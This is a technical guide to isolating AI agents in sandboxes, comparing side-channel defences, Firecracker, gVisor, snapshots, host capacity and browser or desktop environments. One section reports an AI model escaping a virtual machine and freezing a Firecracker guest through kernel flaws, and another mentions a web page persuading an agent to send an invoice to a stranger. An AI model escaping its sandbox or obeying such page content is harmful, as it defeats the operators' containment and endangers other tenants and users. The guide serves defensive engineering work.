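A side channel reveals information through a side effect, such as the time a task takes. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail, so someone who measures the delay can work out the password character by character.

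Processors create similar leaks between tenants. Programs running on the same core share its caches, which are small, fast memories, so one program's activity affects how quickly another can get its data. Some processor flaws also let a program recover traces of another program's data. A separate kernel doesn't prevent these leaks. Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues demonstrated such leaks against Firecracker. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) studied another channel in containers, gVisor and Firecracker, which is how a processor's speed changes with its workload.

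The main defence is to control which tenants share hardware:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Turning SMT off | Two tenants running on the same core at once | Tenants taking turns on a core |
| Core scheduling | Different tenants using a core's two threads at once, while keeping SMT on for each tenant | Tenants taking turns on a core |
| Clearing a core's state between tenants | One tenant recovering what the last one left in the core | Hardware that several cores share |
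| Giving each tenant its own cores | Any sharing of a core or its private caches | The larger cache that several cores share |
| Giving each tenant a physical server | Any sharing of a processor with other tenants | Leaks between one tenant's own programs |

Turning SMT off reduces processing capacity somewhat. Core scheduling avoids part of that loss by letting workloads share a core's two threads at the same time only if they trust each other. The host's kernel or hypervisor enforces this, but it works only if the operator correctly specifies which workloads trust each other.

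EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, gives most machines their own cores for as long as they run. Its cheaper "burstable" machines can share a core, but never at the same time, and AWS clears the core's state at each switch. Some machines still share the last-level cache, the largest cache on the processor. A customer can avoid this by choosing a machine big enough to fill a whole processor, which on a typical server with two Intel processors means half the server's full size. Customers can also pay for hardware that nobody else uses.

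These rules separate rented machines from one another, but not the microVMs that an agent service runs inside one of them. An operator who puts several customers' agents on one rented machine has to apply SMT, scheduling and core-allocation rules inside it, or give each customer a separate machine. For a personal agent on a machine with no other tenants, these leaks are usually a minor concern.

The hypervisor's design also affects how strong the boundary is. The processor flaw L1 Terminal Fault was especially dangerous for hypervisors that kept guests' memory within their own address space. AWS notes that Hyper-V and some others needed extensive changes, while Nitro, the hypervisor behind most EC2 machines, already kept that memory separate. AWS is comparing itself with a competitor, but keeping guests' memory out of the hypervisor's address space is a sound design principle.

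Some leaks don't require timing measurements. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried 28 ways of reading information about the host from inside each sandbox. E2B and Microsandbox revealed nothing, Arrakis revealed the processor model, and gVisor revealed the host's total memory and product name. Daytona's container revealed ten details, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. Serial numbers can identify a machine and so show whether two sandboxes share it, but they don't give an attacker access.

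### What has AWS proved about Nitro?

Testing can show that a hypervisor keeps guests apart in the cases tested, while formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every case within a defined model. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes such a proof for part of the Nitro hypervisor.

AWS put its hypervisor's isolation code into a small Rust component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. This component controls all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor can't read customers' data directly and can only make a limited set of requests to the component. AWS therefore has much less code to verify than if every part of the hypervisor could access a virtual machine's memory.

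The proof establishes four properties:

- Nobody without authorisation can read or change a guest's private data.
- Each verified request to the engine does what its specification says.
- The verified code never encounters a runtime error.
- The code never makes memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer.

This proof is stronger evidence than a clean flaw record because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has looked in the right place. But it covers less than the phrase "formally verified cloud hypervisor" might suggest. So far, it covers the requests for starting, running and shutting down virtual machines, and AWS plans to extend it to the engine's other security-related parts. It assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. The four properties don't include a guarantee against timing leaks or a guest losing service.

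The engine is available only on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor. It separates EC2 machines from one another, so its proofs don't cover Firecracker, gVisor or a customer's own copy of KVM running inside an EC2 machine. AWS says it plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would let them check whether the specification omits anything important.

### What changes when the attacker is an AI model?

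*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, August 2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as the company's latest cybersecurity-specific model. The escape matters even to operators whose agents have no cybersecurity training, because an outside attacker could use a similar model to find a way out of their sandboxes.

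Even a virtual display adds code that an attacker can exploit, according to the security company Trail of Bits. An agent that only runs scripts doesn't need a display, sound or USB, so its operator should choose a virtual machine without them.

Patching also has to be faster. Many stable Linux distributions keep an old version of each program and copy security fixes into it, which is called backporting. Trail of Bits now considers this too slow, and advises treating a distribution as vulnerable if it doesn't receive upstream fixes immediately. This standard is demanding because frequent updates can break things, but a capable model can search a host for known, unpatched flaws much faster than a human team can. A host can get fixes quickly without adopting every new feature, and new features can introduce flaws. Firecracker's PCI flaw, for example, arrived with an optional new feature.

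The result doesn't transfer directly to a minimal VMM. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) introduces the finding with the words "It won't work", but Trail of Bits also ran the agent against Firecracker, and the agent failed to escape. Firecracker lacks much of the device code found in a general-purpose VMM, so attacks that depend on the missing code won't work. Attacks on KVM or the rest of the host kernel could still work, because Firecracker uses both.

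One failed attempt doesn't show that Firecracker is safe from such a model, and Trail of Bits says the agent might have succeeded with more time. The agent did freeze the machine, using kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed. On a shared host, that would stop every other customer's work without any data crossing the boundary. Trail of Bits recommends updating the kernel promptly, giving agents only the access they need, monitoring them, limiting how long they can run, and starting each task in a clean environment. Time limits and clean starts help even when the operator doesn't know which flaws remain, because they make an attacker start over.

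## What does each cost in time and memory?

Trail of Bits recommends starting each task in a clean environment, which is practical only if new sandboxes start quickly and use little memory. Much of the detailed evidence on this is several years old. In 2020, Agache and colleagues at AWS measured Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU on a bare-metal AWS server with 48 cores and 384 GB of memory. These are a vendor's figures, although AWS published the scripts and data. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Young, Zhu and colleagues tested gVisor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison on a server with 16 cores and 128 GB of memory. Because the hardware and methods differ, comparing each sandbox with plain Linux on the same server is safer than comparing Firecracker's figures directly with gVisor's.

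### How long does a sandbox take to start?

Agache and colleagues timed each boot from the launch of the VMM until the guest's kernel started its first program. Each guest had one virtual processor, 256 MB of memory and no network card. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor booted about twice as fast as QEMU when Firecracker was configured in advance. Starting many guests at once made little difference. With 50 launches in progress at a time, 99% of the pre-configured Firecracker guests booted within 146 milliseconds (ms), and with 100, within 153 ms.

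The guest's kernel affected these times more than the choice of VMM did. Replacing AWS's minimal kernel with the standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel added 900 ms, partly because the Ubuntu kernel searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. An operator who switches to a general-purpose kernel for one missing feature may therefore lose most of Firecracker's speed. Logging to the serial console added up to 70 ms, and a network card added about 20 ms.

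Young and colleagues instead timed the creation and removal of a whole Docker container, which took 0.10 to 0.17 seconds longer with gVisor than with runc. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up time to Docker and suggests starting runsc directly to avoid it.

| Sandbox | Time | What it covers | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Under 125 ms | Booting to the first program | Agache and colleagues, 2020 (vendor) |
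| Ordinary container | 1.01 s | Creating and removing a Docker container | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| gVisor, KVM platform | 1.12 s | The same | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| gVisor, ptrace platform | 1.18 s | The same | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| Firecracker | About 100 ms | Start-up | Wang and Zheng, 2026 |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | Start-up | Wang and Zheng, 2026 |
| Docker without root | About 300 ms | Start-up | Wang and Zheng, 2026 |

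Wang and Zheng's numbers are rounded and come from a general comparison that favours Sandlock, a competing tool made by Wang's company. They still give reason to doubt that gVisor always starts faster because it has no kernel to boot. Both gVisor and microVMs can start in a fraction of a second, and the container software around the sandbox may take longer than the sandbox itself. There seem to be no comparable public measurements for Hyper-V-isolated containers.

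Boot times also exclude the time Python takes to start and load the spreadsheet script's libraries, which can be longer than the guest's boot.

### What does a system call cost?

In a microVM, the guest's kernel handles most system calls without leaving guest mode, so they take about as long as on plain Linux. gVisor has to intercept every call and pass it to the Sentry. To measure how long this takes, Young and colleagues built three versions of a simple call that returns the time. The Sentry handled the first alone, called the host's kernel for the second, and used the Gofer, its file-handling helper, for the third. They ran the call 100 million times and averaged the results, shown here in microseconds (µs, millionths of a second).

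| How the call was answered | KVM platform | ptrace platform |
|---|---|---|
| By the Sentry alone | 0.63 µs | 9.23 µs |
| By the Sentry, with a call to the host's kernel | 5.96 µs | 9.71 µs |
| By the Sentry, with help from the Gofer | 45.5 µs | 51.1 µs |

The same call took 0.22 µs on plain Linux and 0.29 µs in an ordinary container.

Many older complaints about gVisor's speed concern ptrace, which systrap has replaced. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes a way to make systrap faster. Programs on Intel and AMD processors often make system calls with the same seven-byte pair of instructions. When gVisor's signal handler finds this pair, gVisor can overwrite it with a jump to its own code, so later calls from that place in the program skip the seccomp filter and the signal. This didn't work on ARM processors in 2023, so a test on one type of processor may not predict speed on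 the other.

*Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant*, published by gVisor (2021), reports that intercepting a system call takes about 0.8 µs, while an ordinary Linux call takes about 0.07 µs. Ant, a Chinese financial technology company that uses gVisor heavily, is a satisfied user writing on the project's own blog, but its interception figure agrees fairly well with the university's result for KVM.

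gVisor doesn't slow down calculations, because it lets programs run directly on the processor. Programs also read and write memory they already have at normal speed. But in 2019, gVisor allocated new memory at only about 40% of plain Linux's rate.

### Files and networks

File access caused gVisor's biggest slowdowns in 2019. Opening and closing a file on the host took 518 µs, compared with 2.4 µs in an ordinary container, because each open went through the Gofer. Opening and closing a file in the Sentry's memory took 28.4 µs. Once a file was open, the slowdown depended mostly on the size of each read. Small reads were up to 11 times slower than in a container, but speeds were nearly equal at 64 KB per read for files in the Sentry's memory and at about 1 MB for files on the host.

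This matters for Python because importing a library involves opening and reading many small files. Young and colleagues imported nine popular libraries, including NumPy and Matplotlib, and usually found gVisor two to four times slower than a container when the files were on the host. Moving the files into the Sentry's memory cut the import time by 40 to 70%, and some libraries then loaded faster than in the container. The read-only disk images that gVisor can map into memory should help similarly.

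The 518 µs figure is out of date for most installations, because directfs now lets the Sentry open files without the Gofer. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents running in gVisor on Kubernetes, estimates that gVisor added 20 to 40% overhead to sequential reads and 2 to 5 ms to opening a network connection. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 ms for each response from the model, so neither delay made much difference. Slower reads would matter more for an agent that compiles software all day.

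Firecracker's weakness in 2020 was its virtual disk, which handled one request at a time. The physical disks could do more than 340,000 random 4 KB reads per second, but a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000, or 52 MB per second. Individual small reads were less affected, taking about 49 µs longer than on the physical disk. Large writes looked fast partly because Firecracker didn't force data onto the physical disk at the time, so a host crash could have lost it. Agache and colleagues expected to fix both limits, so current users would do well to measure their own version before relying on these numbers.

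Firecracker and gVisor both did poorly in network tests, but the slowdown would matter to few agents. Firecracker carried about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 for the host alone and mostly around 20 or more for Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU. AWS hadn't found Firecracker's network speed to be a limitation in production. gVisor downloaded a 1 GB file at 34% of the ordinary speed on its KVM platform and 54% on ptrace, but there was little difference for a 1 MB file. Installing a few packages is closer to the 1 MB download, so gVisor should slow it less than fetching a large dataset.

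### When does a microVM overtake gVisor?

Suppose that gVisor starts sooner than a microVM but adds more time to each system call. Let S be the start-up time, c the extra cost of a system call compared with plain Linux, and n the number of calls. The sandbox then adds S + nc to a task. The two options add the same amount when

n = (S_microVM − S_gVisor) / (c_gVisor − c_microVM).

For example, if a microVM starts in 125 ms, gVisor starts in 50 ms, and each call takes 1 µs longer in gVisor, the microVM makes up gVisor's 75 ms lead after 75,000 calls. A task finishes sooner in gVisor only if it makes fewer calls than that.

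The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each of these variations changes one part of the example and assumes the microVM adds no overhead per call.

| Assumption | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| The original example | 75,000 calls |
| Ant's figures, a difference of 0.73 µs | About 103,000 calls |
| The old ptrace platform, about 9 µs | About 8,300 calls |
| Opening host files through the Gofer, about 516 µs | About 145 files |
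| Wang and Zheng's start-up times | None, because the microVM is ahead from the start |

Bogomolov's benchmarks give some idea of how heavily real tasks use system calls. Converting a video with ffmpeg needs few, since nearly all the time goes into calculation. Training a small machine-learning model needs more, and compiling Abseil, a C++ library, needs a great many because the compiler keeps opening and reading files. The database Redis also depends heavily on system calls because it does little other work for each request. It makes one call to read each request and another to write the answer, so 37,500 small requests are enough to reach 75,000 calls.

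Totalling one spreadsheet or drawing a chart is probably below the break-even point if Python's files are already in the sandbox. Compiling a large project, installing packages with tens of thousands of small files, or testing a program against a database is probably above it.

Exceeding it is often harmless, though. A million extra microseconds is one second, about as long as one model response. Even a build that made ten million calls would take about ten seconds longer in gVisor, if the Sentry could handle every call by itself. The difference matters more to a company that runs such builds thousands of times a day, or whose calls mostly involve files on the host.

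How often the agent needs a new sandbox can matter as much. Wang and Zheng note that one task may run commands dozens of times a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new microVM for each one, at 125 ms per start, would add 3.75 seconds to every minute of work. Keeping one sandbox for the whole session adds 125 ms once, but files and processes from one command then remain for the next.

### Starting sandboxes before anyone needs them

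A warm pool hides the start-up time. The service boots several sandboxes in advance, gives one to each new task, and then boots a replacement, so the user waits only for the handover. AWS Lambda keeps a small pool like this on each server because even 125 ms is too long to delay a customer's request.

Agache and colleagues use Little's law, a result from the study of queues, to calculate the pool's average size as the number of sandboxes needed per second multiplied by the seconds each takes to create. At eight new sandboxes a second and 0.125 seconds each, the pool needs one sandbox on average. If each took five seconds because it also had to load an application, the pool would need 40. Sudden rushes require a larger pool, since the law gives only an average.

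Some services keep much larger pools. *Agent Sandboxes*, a sizing guide from the AI software company Unique, recommends a warm pool for half the expected number of simultaneous users. With 100 users and 4 GiB of memory per sandbox, that means reserving 200 GiB for idle sandboxes. Unique presumably wants to allow for slow starts on Kubernetes, which may have to add a machine before it can place another sandbox.

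Agache and colleagues concluded that an idle sandbox should cost about 40% as much as a busy one, as long as other sandboxes can use its processor time. They based this on their estimate that memory makes up about 40% of a modern server's purchase cost.

A sandbox should never return to the pool once a customer's code has run in it. Lambda reuses a microVM only for later calls to the same function and replaces it within 12 hours.

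### How does a snapshot work?

A snapshot saves the work of starting up, so the service doesn't have to repeat it or keep every sandbox in memory. *SnapFaaS*, an academic project on snapshots for cloud functions, started from the observation that many functions run for only hundreds of milliseconds. A boot that takes just as long can double the cost of running them. With snapshots, a new microVM starts in four steps:

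1. **Build.** The service boots one microVM, installs the software and starts it. For the spreadsheet agent, Python could already have its data-analysis libraries loaded.
2. **Save.** The VMM pauses the guest and writes its memory, processor registers and device settings to files. The service keeps a matching copy of the disk.
3. **Resume.** A new VMM process reads the saved settings, connects the memory file and lets the guest continue from the instruction where it stopped. The guest's kernel doesn't boot again.
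4. **Load memory on demand.** Most of the saved memory stays in the file at first. When the guest uses a part that isn't loaded, the processor interrupts it, and the host's kernel fetches a small block called a page. If the guest changes a page, the host gives it a private copy and leaves the file as it was.

AWS uses this method in Lambda MicroVMs, a service for running code written by users or AI. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* explains that the service builds the customer's application once and starts every later copy from a snapshot. The service can also save a sandbox that has been idle for a set time, free its memory, and resume it when the next request arrives.

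AWS markets these starts as near-instant, but its instructions for running Claude agents on the service give a range of “sub-second to single-digit seconds”. Cui, an independent consultant, also describes them as taking seconds. That is slower than Firecracker's 125 ms boot, which produces an almost empty system, but a snapshot can resume with several gigabytes of programs and data in use.

Loading memory on demand makes the resume quick but moves some of the delay into the first task. If the spreadsheet script needs a library whose pages are still in the file, it has to wait for them to load. *TideSand* (2026), a paper on sharing servers among agents, describes several systems that reduce the wait or the memory used. One, AgentZip, compresses a sandbox's memory while the agent waits for the model and restores pages before the agent needs them. Another, TrEnv-X, starts sandboxes from memory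 templates kept in a shared pool.

Sharing pages of a file between customers' sandboxes is a security risk, however, because one customer's code may be able to tell from small timing differences which pages another has read. Agache and colleagues recommend that public clouds not share files between microVMs and that they turn off the Linux feature that merges identical pages. An operator with several customers can keep a separate snapshot file for each one and share pages only among that customer's sandboxes. This uses more memory than sharing across customers, but less than booting and loading every sandbox separately.

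### What goes wrong when sandboxes are identical?

Starting 100 sandboxes from one snapshot copies everything that was in memory 100 times, including values that should be unique. The most serious case is the seed, the hidden starting value a computer uses to generate random numbers. Unless each sandbox gets a new seed, two customers' sandboxes can generate the same encryption key or login token.

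Duplicate identifiers cause less dramatic problems. If a program chose a unique name for itself before the snapshot, all 100 copies will use that name. Their log entries are then hard to tell apart, and a service that uses the name to detect repeated requests may mistake new requests for repeats and ignore them.

Copying also breaks open connections. If the program had connected to a database, each copy resumes as though it still has that connection, but the database has a record of only one. The copies may send conflicting messages, or the database may close the connection. The guest's clock will also be wrong, and temporary passwords may have expired.

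| What the copies share | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The seed in the guest's kernel | Use VMGenID, the device that signals a resume, with a Linux kernel that reseeds in response |
| Seeds inside programs | Run a hook, a piece of code that the service calls after resuming, to reseed or restart the program |
| Names, keys and tokens | Create them after resuming, or replace any that already exist |
| Network connections | Close them before saving and reconnect after resuming |
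| The clock and temporary passwords | Correct the clock and get new passwords after resuming |

Many programs take a seed from the kernel once and then generate their own random numbers, so reseeding the kernel alone isn't enough. AWS provides hooks for this in Lambda MicroVMs and warns that applications may need them if they create unique content, connect to a network or load short-lived data during startup. According to tianpan.co's *the warm sandbox pool* (2026), a team that builds its own snapshot system has to do this work itself.

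Saving the snapshot before the program creates any secrets avoids much of the problem. It's also worth starting two copies and comparing their random numbers, names and keys before customers use the system.

Suspending a sandbox and resuming it once doesn't create a duplicate, though its connections and passwords may still have expired. Duplicates appear if the operator resumes the same saved state twice, for instance to let an agent try two solutions from the same halfway point.

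### How much memory does one sandbox need?

Agache and colleagues found that Firecracker used about 3 MB of memory beyond what was assigned to the guest, compared with about 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. This overhead hardly changed with the size of the guest, so QEMU's overhead matters most when guests are small. Young and colleagues report that gVisor's engineers designed it to use about 15 MB. The Sentry needs more as programs open files and connections.

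The programs inside a guest usually need far more memory than this. Cortex's *sandboxing agents part 2*, a software company's account of building its own system, describes running agents in Firecracker guests with 4 GiB of memory. Once an agent had started a compiler, a browser and other development tools, the guest could occupy several gigabytes on the host, however small the Firecracker process was. Unique's sizing guide also assigns 4 GiB to each sandbox. At that size, replacing QEMU with Firecracker saves only about 3% of the memory.

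Disk space can become a problem in the same way. Cortex's guests had 40 GiB disk images, and most agents changed only a few files. Copying the image for every agent would have wasted time and space. With copy-on-write, guests share one original image and store only the blocks they change.

### How many sandboxes fit on a host?

AWS allows at most five Nitro Sandboxes, its Firecracker microVMs for rented machines, per virtual processor (vCPU), according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). A host with 96 vCPUs and 384 GiB of memory can therefore run at most 5 × 96 = 480 sandboxes. The host's memory also limits the number, to 384 GiB divided by the memory per sandbox.

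| Memory per sandbox | Number that fit in memory | Number the cap allows | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 MiB | 768 | 480 | 480, set by the cap |
| 1 GiB | 384 | 480 | 384, set by memory |
| 4 GiB | 96 | 480 | 96, set by memory |

The processor and memory limits are equal when each sandbox takes 0.8 GiB of memory, or about 819 MiB. If sandboxes are smaller than that, extra memory in the host would go unused. If they are larger, extra processors wouldn't make room for more of them.

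The host's operating system also needs memory. Reserving 16 GiB for it would leave room for 368 sandboxes of 1 GiB instead of 384. Firecracker's overhead would take the place of only about one more sandbox, and QEMU's about 40. Unique's guide gives a more conservative figure of about six 4 GiB sandboxes for a machine with 8 vCPUs and 32 GiB. The example host is 12 times as large, so the same ratio would give it about 72 sandboxes instead of 96.

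With 480 sandboxes on 96 vCPUs, each would get only a fifth of a vCPU if all were busy at once. This seldom happens when agents spend much of their time waiting for a model. AWS also relies on this kind of idle time when it promises Lambda workloads ten times the capacity its servers have, and it has tested ratios above 20. Agache and colleagues call this a statistical bet. As a server takes on more unrelated workloads, the relative swings in their combined demand shrink roughly with the square root of the number of workloads. This doesn't help when one customer's agents all start compiling at the same moment.

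Memory is harder to overcommit than processor time. Measurements in *TideSand* show that agents use the processor in short bursts but hold their memory between them. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested memory shortages with Firecracker guests on hosts limited to 8, 12 and 16 GB. A simple scheduler that didn't manage memory demand completed only 20 to 70% of attempts, because guests needed extra memory at the same time and the host ran out. The paper's own scheduler took memory back from guests that were waiting for the model and gave it to guests with work to do. It finished work faster than the best fixed limits that avoided every failure.

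Planning is harder still because an agent's task may be a five-second code check or a three-hour migration, and the scheduler can't tell which when it chooses a host, according to tianpan.co. An operator without a scheduler like *TenonAgent*'s should probably set a fixed memory limit based on the peak use of real tasks, not the average.

### What do disabled SMT and nesting cost?

AWS explains that each processor core normally counts as two vCPUs with SMT on and one with it off. Turning SMT off to reduce leaks between tenants would therefore cut the example host from 96 vCPUs to 48. If the cap of five applied to those 48, the host could run at most 240 sandboxes, whether each had 512 MiB or 1 GiB. Memory would become the limit only above 1.6 GiB per sandbox.

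Using Nitro Sandboxes on machines with SMT halves the number of vCPUs, which InfoQ describes as losing half the compute. The loss in finished work is usually smaller, because two threads on one core share the same circuits. AWS's Graviton processors don't use SMT, so they lose nothing. Microsoft accepts a similar loss in Azure Data Explorer, its data-analysis service. Microsoft's *Sandboxes in VM sizes not supporting nested virtualization* states that enabling sandboxes there turns off hyper-threading, Intel's name for SMT, and takes about 20 GB of disk space on each machine.

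Nested virtualisation slows the work done inside each sandbox. sjramblings' *AWS Finally Launches Nested Virtualisation on EC2* cites Google's advice to expect a performance loss of at least 10% for compute-heavy tasks, and possibly more for tasks that use disks and networks. At a 10% loss, the example host's 96 vCPUs would do the work of about 86, while its memory would hold nearly as many sandboxes as before.

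Renting a whole bare-metal server avoids that loss but is wasteful for an operator with only a few agents. It was the only option on AWS until 2026, when AWS began to allow nested KVM and Hyper-V on its C8i, M8i and R8i machines, according to Techzine's *AWS breidt EC2 uit met ondersteuning voor geneste virtualisatie*. Operators who already fill whole servers have more reason to stay on bare metal.

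Nesting can also reverse the break-even result. A 10% loss adds about a minute to a ten-minute build. At 1 µs per call, gVisor would have to intercept 60 million system calls to add as much. On a rented virtual machine, gVisor with systrap may be faster than a nested microVM even for work that makes many system calls. It's worth timing a typical build in both before paying for bare metal.

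## What do browsing and computer-use agents need?

Suppose the owner of the sales spreadsheet asks the agent to log in to a supplier's website, download last month's invoices, and enter them into an accounting program that runs only on Windows. The sandbox now needs a web browser, a screen and a logged-in account, and the work may take an hour. Start-up time matters much less than for a short script, because even ten seconds is a tiny part of an hour. Memory matters more, since the sandbox holds it the whole time.

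A computer-use agent works in a loop. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer guide to operating a desktop with Claude, describes how the model requests a screenshot, then a click at particular coordinates. The developer's program carries out the click in the sandbox and returns the result. The model can also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. If a person has to approve important actions, the program should get approval before each one, because one batch can complete a multi-step task.

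A job that stays inside web pages may not need a desktop. With the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), a program can open pages, fill in forms and press buttons without moving a mouse. But CDP can't handle things outside the page, such as print dialogs and system alerts. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser adds OS-level interaction capabilities* (2026) announced mouse and keyboard control for these cases in AWS's hosted browser for agents. Anthropic recommends its separate browser tool for tasks inside web pages. That seems a good default for security too, because a sandbox without a desktop has fewer programs to attack.

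### The browser's own sandbox

Browsers are designed to run untrusted code. Any page or advertisement can send images, fonts and JavaScript crafted to exploit a flaw. Chrome limits the damage by dividing its work among several processes. Renderer processes, which have very few rights, parse pages and run their scripts. Other processes with more rights handle files and network connections for the renderers.

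Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* explains how Chrome isolates renderers on Linux. Chrome puts each renderer in new namespaces, where it can't see other processes or use the network directly. It also confines the renderer to an empty, read-only directory, so code that takes over the renderer can't open the agent's downloads or Chrome's cookie file.

Creating those namespaces normally requires root. Chrome's older solution is a small helper program that Linux always starts as root. The helper sets up the namespaces, then gives up its privileges. The newer solution is user namespaces, a kernel feature that lets programs create namespaces without root. Chromium has used them since version 43 on kernels that support them.

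Chrome also applies a different seccomp filter to each type of process to protect the kernel from malicious code. The filters and namespaces depend on each other. According to Chromium, the namespaces stop processes with different filters from interfering with one another, and they block network access, which is difficult to do with a filter.

Chrome's developers can fit these filters closely to the program because they test it before release. They still need a complete list of the system calls it might make, including those from code they didn't write, and Chromium says this list can be hard to produce.

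### Why people turn it off in containers

Chrome's sandbox often doesn't work in an ordinary Docker container. Docker's default filter stops programs from creating namespaces unless they have broad administrative rights, which blocks both the user-namespace method and the root helper. Chrome then won't start, so people commonly run it with `--no-sandbox`, which turns off both its own namespaces and filters.

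An attacker who exploits a flaw in a renderer then gets all the rights of the account that runs the browser. For the invoice agent, that means access to the downloaded invoices, the network and the cookies for every site the agent has logged in to. The attacker can also make any system call that Docker allows. Docker allows far more calls than Chrome's own filter does, so more of the host's kernel is open to attack.

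An operator can instead write a Docker filter that lets Chrome create namespaces. This restores the browser's sandbox, but it also lets other programs in the container make the same calls, which the host's kernel handles. CVE-2022-0185, the older kernel flaw that gVisor's developers cite, depended on calls of this kind. With an ordinary container, the operator therefore has to choose between a less protected browser and a more exposed host.

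A microVM avoids this choice because Chrome creates its namespaces in the guest kernel, where the operator can allow them without exposing the host kernel. gVisor's Sentry also handles namespace calls itself. An operator should still check that Chrome starts with its sandbox on, since many ready-made browser images include the `--no-sandbox` option.

A browser running in a microVM still needs its own sandbox. The cookies and invoices are inside the microVM with the browser, so only the browser's sandbox separates them from a hostile page.

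| What goes wrong | What the browser's sandbox does | What a microVM or gVisor does |
|---|---|---|
| A page exploits a flaw in a renderer | Blocks direct access to files and the network | Protects the host if the attacker gets out of the browser |
| The agent runs a harmful script outside the browser | Nothing | Protects the host |
| A page persuades the model to send an invoice to a stranger | Nothing | Nothing |

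In the last case the browser and the kernel work as intended, so the defence has to come from restricting the agent's account permissions and network access.

### Two ways to provide a screen

To a program, a screen is mainly a framebuffer, a block of memory that holds each pixel's colour. AWS's examples use a screen of 1456 by 819 pixels, which takes about 4.8 MB at four bytes per pixel. The VMM can provide the screen as a virtual device, or software in the guest can draw it in the guest's own memory.

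With a virtual display device, the VMM emulates a graphics card. The guest's driver prepares the picture in memory and notifies the VMM when part of it changes. The VMM shows it in a window on the host or sends it to a remote viewer. This works while the guest is still booting, and often after its desktop has crashed. It also needs no remote-access software in the guest, which is convenient for an unmodified Windows system.

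The disadvantage is that the VMM has to process more data from a guest that may be hostile, including picture sizes and memory addresses. 3D acceleration adds much more code, because the host then carries out the guest's drawing commands, often through its own graphics driver. Trail of Bits' warning about virtual displays applies to this design.

Anthropic's example environment draws the screen inside the sandbox instead. It uses Xvfb, a display server for X11, a common window system on Linux. Xvfb keeps the picture in ordinary memory and doesn't need a graphics card. The steps are:

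1. A program such as Firefox asks Xvfb to draw its window.
2. Xvfb updates the framebuffer.
3. A tool in the sandbox turns the framebuffer into an image file and sends it out over the network.
4. The developer's program passes the image to the model and receives an action, such as a click.
5. The tool in the sandbox gives the click to Xvfb, which delivers it to Firefox as if it came from a mouse.

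Firecracker has no display device, but a Firecracker microVM can still run a full Linux desktop because the VMM only has to carry network packets. The same method works in gVisor, which has no VMM. Without a GPU, the CPU has to draw everything, which is fine for forms and spreadsheets but slow for video or 3D graphics.

Drawing the screen inside the guest has its own risks. If a person needs to watch, the guest usually runs a server that streams the screen and accepts mouse and keyboard input. Anyone who can connect to that server and get past its login can control the desktop, so the operator should block access to it from the public internet and other sandboxes. The program that opens the screenshots outside the guest should also handle malformed images safely, but it can run as a separate process with few privileges, so a flaw in it needn't endanger the VMM.

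Windows can also send its screen over a network. In Windows 365 for Agents, each virtual machine, or Cloud PC, contains a control program that receives the agent's clicks and typing. Microsoft says a person can watch through a live media stream. The user connection needs no open port on the Cloud PC because, according to Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026), the person's device and the Cloud PC both connect outwards to Microsoft's cloud, which joins the two connections.

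A compromised guest controls what appears on the screen whichever method an operator chooses, so a person who takes over from the agent to enter a password could be typing it into a fake login page.

### What current products offer

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser gives an agent a hosted copy of Chrome. AWS's *Session management*, written during the product's preview in 2025, says that each session runs in its own microVM, and that AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory when the session ends. A 2026 version of AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* describes a "containerized environment" instead. Both could be accurate, since a container can run inside a microVM. A customer who needs the stronger isolation of a microVM should ask AWS whether each session still gets its own.

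Windows 365 for Agents suits the accounting part of the invoice job, which needs a Windows desktop. It became generally available in June (Microsoft, 2026). Its Cloud PCs are Azure virtual machines that run in Microsoft's own subscription, so Microsoft's hypervisor provides the isolation boundary. An agent checks out a Cloud PC from a pool, has sole use of it, and returns it afterwards. Some Cloud PCs run Linux, such as those Microsoft uses for Researcher, a Microsoft 365 Copilot agent that can navigate websites.

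Developers have to supply the computer that Anthropic's computer-use tool controls, and Anthropic recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. When Anthropic released the first version in 2024, the software developer Simon Willison noted that its demo was a Docker container with a VNC (screen-sharing) server. The current example also runs in Docker. That's a reasonable way to try the tool, but an agent that visits arbitrary websites needs a stronger boundary. The developer can probably run much the same container image under gVisor or Kata Containers.

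| | AgentCore Browser | Windows 365 for Agents | Anthropic's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A microVM for each session, according to the 2025 preview | An Azure virtual machine | The developer chooses |
| Session length | 15 minutes by default, 8 hours at most | No maximum, but a session ends after 30 minutes without a request | The developer chooses |
| What the next session inherits | Nothing, unless it loads a saved profile | Nothing | The developer chooses |
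| Human takeover | Yes, through a live view | Yes, through screen sharing | The developer has to provide it, and the Docker example does |

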